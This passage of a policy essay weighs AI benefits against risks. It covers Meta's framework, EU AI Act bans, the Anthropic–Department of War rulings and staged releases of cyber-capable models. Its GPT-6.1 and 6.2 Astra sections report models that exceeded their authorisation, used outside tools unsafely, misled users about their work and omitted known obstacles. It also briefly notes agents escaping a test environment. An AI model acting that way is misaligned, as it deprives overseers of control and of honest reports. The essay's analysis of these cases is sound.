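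The release still has a net benefit, though it falls from $0.5 billion to $0.3 billion. The developer could refuse a second safeguard that cost $600 million and removed only $20 million of expected harm. The Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace regulator, has no formula for when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the harm it prevents, but has referred to factors of 2 to 10 for risks to the public, with higher factors for higher risks.

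The rule gives up some expected value for a much lower chance of disaster, which is sensible when the probabilities may be badly wrong. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies the same test to AI, as part of a case for borrowing more from established safety engineering. But the test concerns the cost of safeguards, so a developer could meet it with a product that nobody needs.

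The EU AI Act counts benefits at a different point, when the European Commission decides whether to add a use to the high-risk list. Under Article 7, the Commission may add a use if it falls within one of the listed areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already there. It must consider 11 criteria, including the size and likelihood of the benefits to individuals, groups or society. Other criteria include whether people can opt out of the system's results, whether they are in a weak position compared with the deployer, and how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome.

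A large benefit can therefore help keep a whole category of use off the list, but it does not help an individual provider whose use is already listed. The stakes are also lower than in a decision to release, because listing a use imposes duties but does not ban it.

### Meta's framework

Meta considers benefits more explicitly than most AI developers do. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, staff record a new model's expected abilities, planned form of release, intended uses and anticipated benefits. They use this record to choose comparable models, from Meta and other companies, to track the new one against. At this stage, they use the anticipated benefits mainly to predict risk.

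Before release, Meta staff assess the risk that remains after safeguards. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk then approves the model, asks for more tests or requires more safeguards. If a model's risk is high or critical before safeguards, Meta may deploy it only if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". A bigger benefit does not raise that limit, so on paper Meta does not trade benefits against catastrophic risk.

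Benefits mainly affect the choice of safeguards. Meta wants safeguards that reduce serious risks while preserving the benefits the model was built for. If a model is very good at finding software flaws, Meta plans to study how much this helps defenders and how much it helps attackers, and to consider giving defenders special access. It also sees a case for letting trusted scientists use a model's chemical and biological abilities with fewer restrictions.

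Meta concedes that measuring benefits is an imperfect science. Risks and benefits emerge gradually and at different speeds, scientific research is very hard to value, and even a gain in revenue or productivity doesn't show how much it matters to society. These are fair points, but Meta proposes no method for dealing with them. It promises to publish a report with each major model that covers risks, test results, safeguards and the reasons for the decision, but its description of the report doesn't include an estimate of benefits.

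The limit leaves room for judgement. As an example of what it would accept, Meta says a model should give safe answers to at least 80% of requests in a test about biological weapons, and to at least 40% when testers use typical techniques for getting round refusals. Meta may demand more where the risk is greater. But someone who rates a model as moderate risk when it fails 60% of the time under attack may have been influenced by how useful it is, and an outsider could not tell.

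Meta's April revision loosened the responses to its top risk categories but widened the categories themselves. It replaced "stop" at the critical level with "develop with mitigations", and "do not release" at the high level with "deploy with mitigations". A model now reaches the high level if it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, whereas before it had to be what made the catastrophe possible.

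| Procedure | How benefits count | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | They offset expected harm dollar for dollar. | Whoever does the sum |
| FDA review | The company must demonstrate them, and reviewers weigh them against risks and existing treatments. | The regulator |
| British rule | They do not excuse a missing safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate. | The employer, who must be able to prove it |
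| EU high-risk list | They are one of 11 criteria for a whole category of use. | The European Commission |
| Meta | They influence the choice of safeguards but do not raise the risk limit. | Meta |

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Benefit and risk can come from the same trait. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model*, the model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and was better at handling complex jobs alone. It also sometimes misled users about what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model could continue a task without asking permission and, in some cases, use outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

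Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness", where laziness means giving up when a task becomes difficult. She said GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

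A customer might ask a model to repair a program but block the model's access to a folder it needs. A model that gives up easily would stop and report that it cannot continue, while a persistent one would look for another way, which could be a harmless workaround or using somebody else's password. Training the model to keep trying makes both the workaround and the password use more likely.

Invented figures for three versions of such a model show why the break-even rule is not enough here. The harm is again $500 billion.

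| Version | Benefit | Added probability of harm | Expected harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops early | $1.0 billion | 0.02% | $0.1 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Asks before risky steps | $1.6 billion | 0.1% | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Rarely stops | $2.0 billion | 0.3% | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion |

All three pass the rule, so a developer that had built only the third would release it. But compared with the second, the third adds only $0.4 billion of benefit and $1 billion of expected harm. The developer should therefore compare a release with the best version it could make instead, including one that takes a few more months. OpenAI did roughly this. It said it hoped to reuse the underlying model in later versions and would investigate what had caused the problems.

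Jain described the balance OpenAI tries to strike in training, but explained the decision itself by saying that the model had not met a standard. OpenAI may also have weighed the lost benefits, but it did not announce any estimate of them.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released seven weeks later, seems to stop more readily. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI warns developers that the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation if the user's intention is unclear. Developers can instruct it to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but to check before doing anything destructive or irreversible. This rule is better than a general setting for persistence because it lets the model persist where mistakes are easy to undo, though it relies on the model recognising which steps are irreversible.

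OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 off the market. The fault may have been milder in GPT-6.2, or the benefits may have counted for more, but outsiders cannot tell which without a published figure for the bar.

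### A loss large enough to swamp the sum

Feakins and colleagues observe that the severity of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, can appear infinite even when its chance is negligible. The break-even probability is then zero, so no release can pass. Withholding a useful model might fail the same test, since the model might have helped prevent some other catastrophe.

Putting a finite dollar value on extinction is of limited help. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80,000 trillion, so a benefit of $2 billion a year would break even at an annual extinction probability of about one in 40 million. No existing test of an AI model could distinguish a probability of one in 40 million from one in four million, so the result would depend on a number that nobody can check.

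A better approach is to set a limit on risk first and weigh benefits against risks only for options within it. The Health and Safety Executive does this for risks to individuals. It treats a yearly chance of death above about one in 1,000 for a worker, or one in 10,000 for a member of the public, as unacceptable in nearly all circumstances, and lets employers weigh costs only below that level. Capability thresholds could set such a limit for AI, so that only releases that had already passed would need to be ranked by benefits and risks. Tiny probabilities would still be hard to estimate, but the difficulty would be concentrated in the limit, which outsiders can challenge.

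In the economist Charles Jones's model in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), people who already live comfortably accept only a small risk of extinction in return for higher incomes, because each extra dollar matters less to them. They accept considerably more risk if AI would also help them live longer. An assessment that counts lives lost but not lives extended would therefore be biased against release. But a developer that wants to count longer lives as a benefit should have to show that its own AI model would provide it, as a drug company must for its drug.

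The sum also gives zero probability to any harm nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes a way to reduce this problem. One group writes detailed scenarios of catastrophe, including their causes and what might prevent them. A second group, acting as insurance underwriters, estimates how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would cause. The groups should stay independent so that a scenario's vividness does not raise its estimated probability. The method would give analysts more to include in the sum, but it cannot eliminate the uncertainty, and underwriters' estimates are most reliable where they have past losses to learn from.

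### Harms with no common measure

Adding up benefits and risks requires a common unit, and money suits some harms much better than others. Ziosi and colleagues list economic losses from cyberattacks, physical injury from weapons, the erosion of trust and violations of rights, and note that these may seem impossible to add together. They find little research on whether traditional methods for combining risks work for AI models. Under one existing method, a new risk is acceptable if other risks have been reduced by at least as much. This would let a developer offset more discrimination with fewer cyberattacks, which the people facing discrimination would have good reason to reject.

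People compare unlike things all the time, and a developer that releases a model has accepted some rate of exchange between its benefits and harms, whether or not it states one. This is one defence of adding benefits and harms into a single total, but it doesn't show that the rate was reasonable. An analyst who leaves out a harm because it has no price has also set a rate, by valuing that harm at zero.

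When some harms are hard to put in dollars, it is more useful to leave them out of the total and ask how large they would have to be to change the decision. US agencies have long used this method, called threshold analysis. Suppose releasing an AI model has a net benefit of $50 million a year, before counting the loss of privacy, and would let employers monitor two million workers more closely. The release is worthwhile only if the loss of privacy matters less than $25 a year to each worker on average. Many people would find that easier to judge than the value of privacy in general.

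The method fails when an interest should not be traded for other gains. If the extra monitoring led employers to dismiss workers for joining a union, the dismissals would be wrong even if customers gained more than the workers lost. Courts can protect such interests through the proportionality test.

### Who gains, who is at risk and who counts

A patient who takes a risky drug also receives its benefit. In February 2005 the makers of natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, withdrew it after several patients developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. The FDA allowed it back in 2006 under strict controls, after patients testified that they would accept the risk. The benefits of the flaw-finding model, by contrast, go to its developer and customers, while a successful attack on a power company would hurt people who had never used the model and were never asked to accept the risk.

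Economists often reply that a release is worthwhile if those who gain could compensate those who lose and still be better off. But this doesn't help the losers unless someone actually compensates them, and after a catastrophe the developer may be unable to pay. Suppose the developer would collect the whole $2 billion a year and could lose at most $50 billion before going bankrupt. Its break-even probability is then 4%, however much larger the disaster is. Counting the full harm, the break-even probability would be ten times lower for a $500 billion disaster and 200 times lower for a $10 trillion one.

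Requiring developers to insure against such losses would make them take more of the harm into account, though an insurer can go bankrupt too. A simpler partial remedy is to weigh the effects on people outside the transaction separately, as the EU criteria do by including whether those affected can opt out. If a release would do bystanders more harm than good, the developer should have to explain why the customers' gain justifies it.

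The company with the most to gain usually also makes the estimates. It can get the answer it wants without lying, by choosing the worst case, the baseline and the test of benefit. As the break-even table shows, the choice of worst case alone can change the tolerable risk by a factor of 20. Feakins and colleagues describe a related danger in safety engineering, "paper safety", in which a document meant to test whether a system is safe only confirms a decision already made.

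Developers know their models best, and they sometimes decide against their own interests, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. An outside body would depend on their data, but it could still set the standard or judge the evidence. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in US aviation the regulator, not the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. In drug approval, the company runs the trials and the FDA decides whether they show enough benefit.

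Until AI has a regulator with that role, a developer could publish its calculation with every input: the baseline, the benefit and how it was measured, the worst case and its probability. A critic who thought the probability was ten times too low could then change that figure and see whether the release still passed.

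## Uses ruled out whatever the benefit

Legislators and some companies have banned a few uses of AI outright because they decided that no estimated benefit could justify them.

A ban on a use differs from a high tax on it. Suppose a call-centre company expects to gain €1 million a year from software that infers its workers' emotions from their voices. A tax of €1.2 million a year would stop the company only until its expected gain passed that figure. Under a ban, the size of the gain makes no difference, so the company has no reason to estimate or exaggerate it.

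When a ban is weakly enforced, a company can treat the fine as a cost to weigh against the benefit. Under the EU AI Act, the fine for a banned practice can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the call-centre company put its chance of a €35 million fine at 1% a year, its expected cost would be €350,000 a year, well below its gain. The practice would still be illegal, because paying the fine does not buy permission to continue.

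### The EU's prohibited practices

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits eight practices. The bans have applied since February 2025, so the later delay to the rules for high-risk systems did not affect them.

| Practice | Conditions and exceptions |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques | Banned only if it distorts their behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm |
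| Exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation | Banned on the same conditions |
| Scoring people over time on their behaviour or character | Banned if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime | Banned if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. Software may support a human assessment that already rests on facts linked to a crime. |
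| Building face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV | None |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Allowed for medical or safety reasons |
| Using biometric data to deduce race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs or sexual orientation | Does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data, or some police work |
| Live remote biometric identification by police in public places | Allowed for three purposes, with authorisation |

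Only the ban on scraping faces is unqualified. The bans on manipulation and exploitation require an assessor to estimate the harm, though not the benefit. The rule on scoring introduces a form of weighing with the word "disproportionate".

For live identification, which usually means face recognition, legislators explicitly allowed exceptions that require weighing benefits against harms. Police may use it to search for particular victims of crimes such as abduction and for missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes listed in the law. They must compare the harm of not using it with the consequences for the rights of everyone concerned. A court or an independent authority must approve each use, although in an emergency the police can start first and apply within 24 hours. A country's police can use these exceptions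 only if its own parliament has passed a law allowing them.

This is much like the proportionality test that English courts applied to police cameras in Cardiff, except that legislators have already decided which aims count. A general list of wanted people would not qualify, no matter how useful the police found it.

The July 2026 amendment that delayed the high-risk rules also banned AI that produces child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. For images of adults, it depends on consent, so a product's popularity does not exempt it.

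### Banning an ability

A ban on a use works only if somebody can find out what users are doing. Some people therefore want to stop developers from building certain systems.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported developing it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers whose work led to modern AI.

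Neither condition mentions benefits, so a convincing promise to cure cancer would not be enough to lift the ban. The public support condition also addresses an objection to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which is that the people who would suffer from a catastrophe never agreed to the risk.

The condition about consensus would be hard to satisfy, because scientists would have to agree that a superintelligent system was safe before anyone had built one, using evidence from weaker systems that might behave differently. The signatories could reply that this is why developers should not go ahead, but then the prohibition might never end. The statement also gives no test for when a model counts as superintelligent, and models may surpass people at one task years before another. Shared capability thresholds, which OpenAI proposed in November 2026, would give regulators something to measure. But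 they would restrict developers less than the prohibition, because developers could continue once they had shown adequate safeguards, whether or not the public agreed.

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues, then at Hugging Face, made a more detailed case in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They rank AI agents by how much control the model has. At the bottom, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses between tools, and above that it decides when to continue or stop. At the top, it writes and runs new code on its own. They consider the benefits and risks at each level for values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and find that risks to people increase as the user gives up control. They conclude that developers should stop short of the top level.

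In one of their examples, American computers reported a massive Soviet missile attack in 1980. Staff checked other sources and found that the report was an error. A fully autonomous system might not have had anyone to check.

Their argument weighs risks against benefits but concludes with a ban. Going from "risk rises with autonomy" to "never build the top level" also requires that benefits don't rise as fast as risk, which is much harder to show for a programming assistant than for a missile warning system. Ordinary coding agents already write and run code, so whether the ban covers them depends on how tight their limits must be. But the worry about those limits is reasonable after OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment in July 2026.

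### When a ban beats case-by-case judgement

A ban can do better than case-by-case review when reviewers make mistakes. Suppose companies propose 100 uses of some risky kind, of which five would each do 10 units of net good and 95 would each do 10 units of net harm. A reviewer who judges each proposal correctly 80% of the time would approve four of the good ones and 19 of the bad ones, for a net loss of 150 units. A ban would avoid that loss. It would also give up the 50 units a perfect reviewer would gain, but a reviewer would have to be right 95% of the time just to match the ban.

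If half of the proposals were good, the same reviewer would gain 300 and the ban would be a mistake. The case for a ban therefore depends on how rare the good uses are and how trustworthy the reviewer is. A company is a poor reviewer of its own product because it profits from approval.

Bans also help people resist pressure. Suppose a company's managers reconsider a limit every month, and each time there is a 5% chance that a large customer talks them out of it. The chance that they give way within three years is 84%. A fixed rule protects them if they cannot reopen it every month. A ban is also easier to check, because an inspector can find out whether a company scraped faces from the internet without deciding how much anyone gained from the database.

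The main drawback of a ban is that it also blocks good uses. A ban on software that reads emotions at work stops an oppressive employer, but also one whose staff want the software and agreed to it freely. Legislators can add exceptions, as they did for medical and safety uses, but each exception gives companies something to argue about. A police force that wants to predict crime from personality profiles might add one more piece of information and claim that it no longer relies "solely" on profiling.

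Bans are slow to add or remove. Apps that digitally undress people were already available when the EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but a ban on them took effect only 28 months later. The European Commission can add a use to the Act's high-risk list on its own, but only the EU's legislators can add or remove a prohibition.

### How company limits move

The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. So in Europe, as in the United States, suppliers' own terms set some of the most disputed limits on AI.

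Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses by name. OpenAI then removed those words but kept a ban on using its models to develop or use weapons or to harm people. It said some national security work fitted its mission, such as a project with the Pentagon's research agency on securing open-source software. The change was reasonable, because the old wording could have stopped an army clinic from summarising its notes. But it also removed a rule that outsiders could easily check, since it is much easier to tell whether a customer is an army than whether a task harms people.

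Google's change was larger. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, Google published a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 it deleted the list. Its new principles call for human oversight, respect for international law and human rights, and projects whose likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Two senior executives defended the change by citing global competition in AI and arguing that democracies should lead its development.

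Google had thus replaced a ban with its own weighing of benefits against risks. Neither company needed anyone else's agreement to make its change. A limit that a company is free to change alone can help its managers turn down a customer, but it gives little protection once the managers want the business.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic kept two of its limits under much heavier pressure. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 2026). US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, had looser terms than ordinary customers and could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations.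 Its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see what the department asked Claude to do.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in emails that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

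The limit on autonomous warfare is closer to a strict condition than to a ban, because it could lapse once models become reliable enough. The objection to mass surveillance would instead grow stronger as models improved, because more capable models would make such surveillance easier.

The talks failed in public. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but it would never hold a veto over the department. If Anthropic did not agree by 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February, saying Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience" and that some uses were beyond what today's technology could do safely.

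The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and he signed the formal designations on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, emailed him new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

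Michael, however, says that Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross a red line. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its terms of use. But if Michael is right, Anthropic had offered a ban with exceptions, and someone has to grant each exception. Under the EU's rule on live face recognition, a court or independent authority does this, whereas here the supplier would have done it, perhaps in the middle of an operation.

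### Two rulings on the same facts

Anthropic challenged Hegseth in two courts because he had used two laws. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing before punishing it. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns an "adversary" that may sabotage or subvert a system. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic could not reach into a deployed model and that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, but it still claimed that it could not trust the company.

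A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges on the D.C. Circuit panel upheld the other designation. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law behind it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

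The majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and on the department's fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. The evidence of refusals is weak. In the one incident Lin describes, a public health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem. The fear is more reasonable, since no army wants to discover a model's limits in combat, but it applies to every model that can refuse. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

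| | Ruling in California | Ruling in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Reason for the designation, as the judges saw it | Punishment for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside, August 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, September 2026 |
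| Latest step | Government's earlier appeal still open in October | Request for rehearing by the full court still pending on 20 November |

The two rulings can stand together because they concern different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the California injunction remains in place, but that the department can still exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts under the law the Washington court considered. Contractors have to remove the products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

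Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal in the California case was also still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

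Michael said on television on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms banned battlefield management and weapons development. That claim is hard to reconcile with the court record, which describes two limits, or with the report by RedState, a conservative outlet, that Anthropic had permitted weapons development.

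### Who decides which lawful goals a model serves

Lin first ruled for Anthropic in March. Her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the public debate behind the case. Anthropic says Claude is not ready for two uses and that a government that wants the model must agree not to use it for them. The department says that it, not a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools.

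The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. AFPI's Joel Thayer argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but should not become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. If several suppliers each added their own limits, which lawful operations an army could carry out would depend on which software it had bought.

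The argument applies most strongly to limits that a customer discovers late. Anthropic's two limits were in the contract from the beginning, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. A supplier also knows things about its model that the buyer doesn't. Amodei said he based the limits on how Claude behaves, including how it fails, and was not second-guessing the department's military expertise. That is a good reason for the limit on autonomous weapons but a weaker one for the limit on surveillance, which depends mostly on a view about what the law should forbid, where Anthropic has no special authority.

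Neither court held that a supplier must serve every lawful goal. Lin accepted that the department may choose its suppliers freely, and the department never carried out its threat to compel Anthropic. The dispute is over what the government may do to a supplier that refuses. In Lin's view, it may take its business elsewhere but may not punish the company for its public criticism. The Washington majority also let the department bar its contractors from using the company's products in their work for the department. Anthropic says the ruling leaves US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* also warns that the government could use the ruling against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its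 operational needs.

The argument from rivals applies here too. Hegseth said the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon as the talks with Anthropic collapsed. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater", though as a competitor he was hardly neutral.

Congress could settle the question for every supplier at once. The department asks for all lawful uses, so a law against mass surveillance with AI, or against weapons that choose and kill targets without human control, would exclude those uses from the contract without giving any company a veto. Congress could also decide to allow them. Either way, elected legislators would make the choice, and a supplier that still objected could turn down the contract.

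## Releasing in stages and to selected users

A developer can release a capability in stages, starting with a few users or functions and widening access as evidence comes in, rather than banning a use or allowing it for everyone. Most of the recent examples involve finding software flaws, which both defenders and attackers want help with.

### Telling defenders from attackers

A filter that reads only the text of a request cannot reliably tell who is asking, but a developer can get some of that information by vetting applicants. Suppose 10,000 people want a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, and 9,900 of them are defenders with good reasons for asking while 100 are criminals. A developer that answers everyone helps all 100 criminals, and one that refuses everyone turns away all 9,900 defenders. If the developer instead vets applicants and approves 90% of the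 defenders and 2% of the criminals, it helps 8,910 defenders and two criminals. These figures are invented, and real vetting may work much less well.

Developers who vet users can also switch off a function for ordinary customers or loosen the filters for approved purposes. OpenAI does all of this in Daybreak, a programme for security professionals that The Hacker News (2026) dates to May 2026. OpenAI divided it into two tiers in August (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue removes the filters that screen security requests to OpenAI's general models. Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI has trained specially for security work. Applicants have to prove their identity, attest that their work is authorised and accept monitoring. Since September, individuals have also needed a physical security key, which is sensible because a thief who takes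 over an approved account skips the vetting.

OpenAI also measured how often its models would complete advanced requests, such as linking several exploits together or getting round a login.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

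Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because OpenAI had also trained Sol to refuse them. Daybreak Blue may help more with routine defensive work, which this test did not cover. To serve specialists, OpenAI had to train a separate model that rarely refuses. Anyone who got past the account controls could use that model with few refusals, so the monitoring behind those controls has to be good.

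### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing fake news, and withheld the full version with 1.5 billion parameters. It first published a version less than a tenth of that size, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the feared harms had not appeared by then, probably in part because alternatives were already available.

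OpenAI learned less from the nine months than it might have. Perhaps the smaller versions caused no visible harm because they wrote too badly to be useful to a propagandist, or perhaps nobody noticed the misuse. OpenAI also published each version as a download, so it could have stopped releasing larger versions but could not have withdrawn those already released. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that staging was much use in this case because others could so easily replicate the work, but she thought it might set a precedent.

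For several years, developers tested a model, added safeguards and then released it, instead of making staged release their standard practice. OpenAI did this when it offered GPT-3 through an API. Jack Clark, the OpenAI policy director who had defended GPT-2's staged release before Congress, left the company in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would give its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to organisations doing defensive security work. Eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, received it first, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to find weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code.

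Anthropic had better evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced working exploits for Firefox flaws twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic ran these tests itself and benefits if people believe its model is powerful. But it also named specific flaws that maintainers had since repaired, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

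Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It wanted to develop safeguards for models of this class and try them first on a forthcoming Opus model that posed less risk. It was therefore staging the safeguards as well as access to the model. A faulty filter is less dangerous on a weaker model, but a filter that works there may still fail on a stronger one.

Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave the first results. Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In open-source software, security firms and Anthropic's staff checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% were serious enough for that rating.

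The most useful lesson was that how quickly flaws are fixed depends on who has to fix them. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75. Several maintainers said they were short of time, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. The figure was low partly because the usual 90-day period for fixing a reported flaw had not run out, and because some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic accepted that it was adding to the load on overworked maintainers. Meanwhile, companies using a weaker public model on their own code had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A laboratory test of how well a model finds flaws would not have revealed this difference.

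In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. Anthropic had already relaxed its confidentiality terms so that partners could publish their findings, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. It has good reason to withhold details of an unpatched flaw, because attackers could use them, so outsiders must wait to check much of the evidence on which Anthropic bases its limits.

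On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, health care and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It said it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. Later that month it released a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public, but a US government directive then suspended access to it. In October, Anthropic expanded a separate programme in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access with looser filters, and moved the Glasswing partners, which it had picked itself, into that programme.

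### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI widened access to GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cyberattacks, much faster. It released the model to a limited set of Daybreak organisations on 3 September and planned to add paying ChatGPT users and developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It reserved the advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers and planned to offer them next through Daybreak Blue. The public could therefore use the model for writing and programming while OpenAI was still deciding who should have its most dangerous abilities.

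OpenAI had already used Astra internally, and it reported at the launch that the model triggered roughly half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own programming tasks. The wider release tested the safeguards on ordinary customers. OpenAI warned that its checks might interrupt legitimate work, even long tasks unrelated to security. If a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action, but a task that runs through the API stops. Customers' complaints about such interruptions give OpenAI evidence that a limit is in the wrong place, but attackers who get past a limit have no reason to report it.

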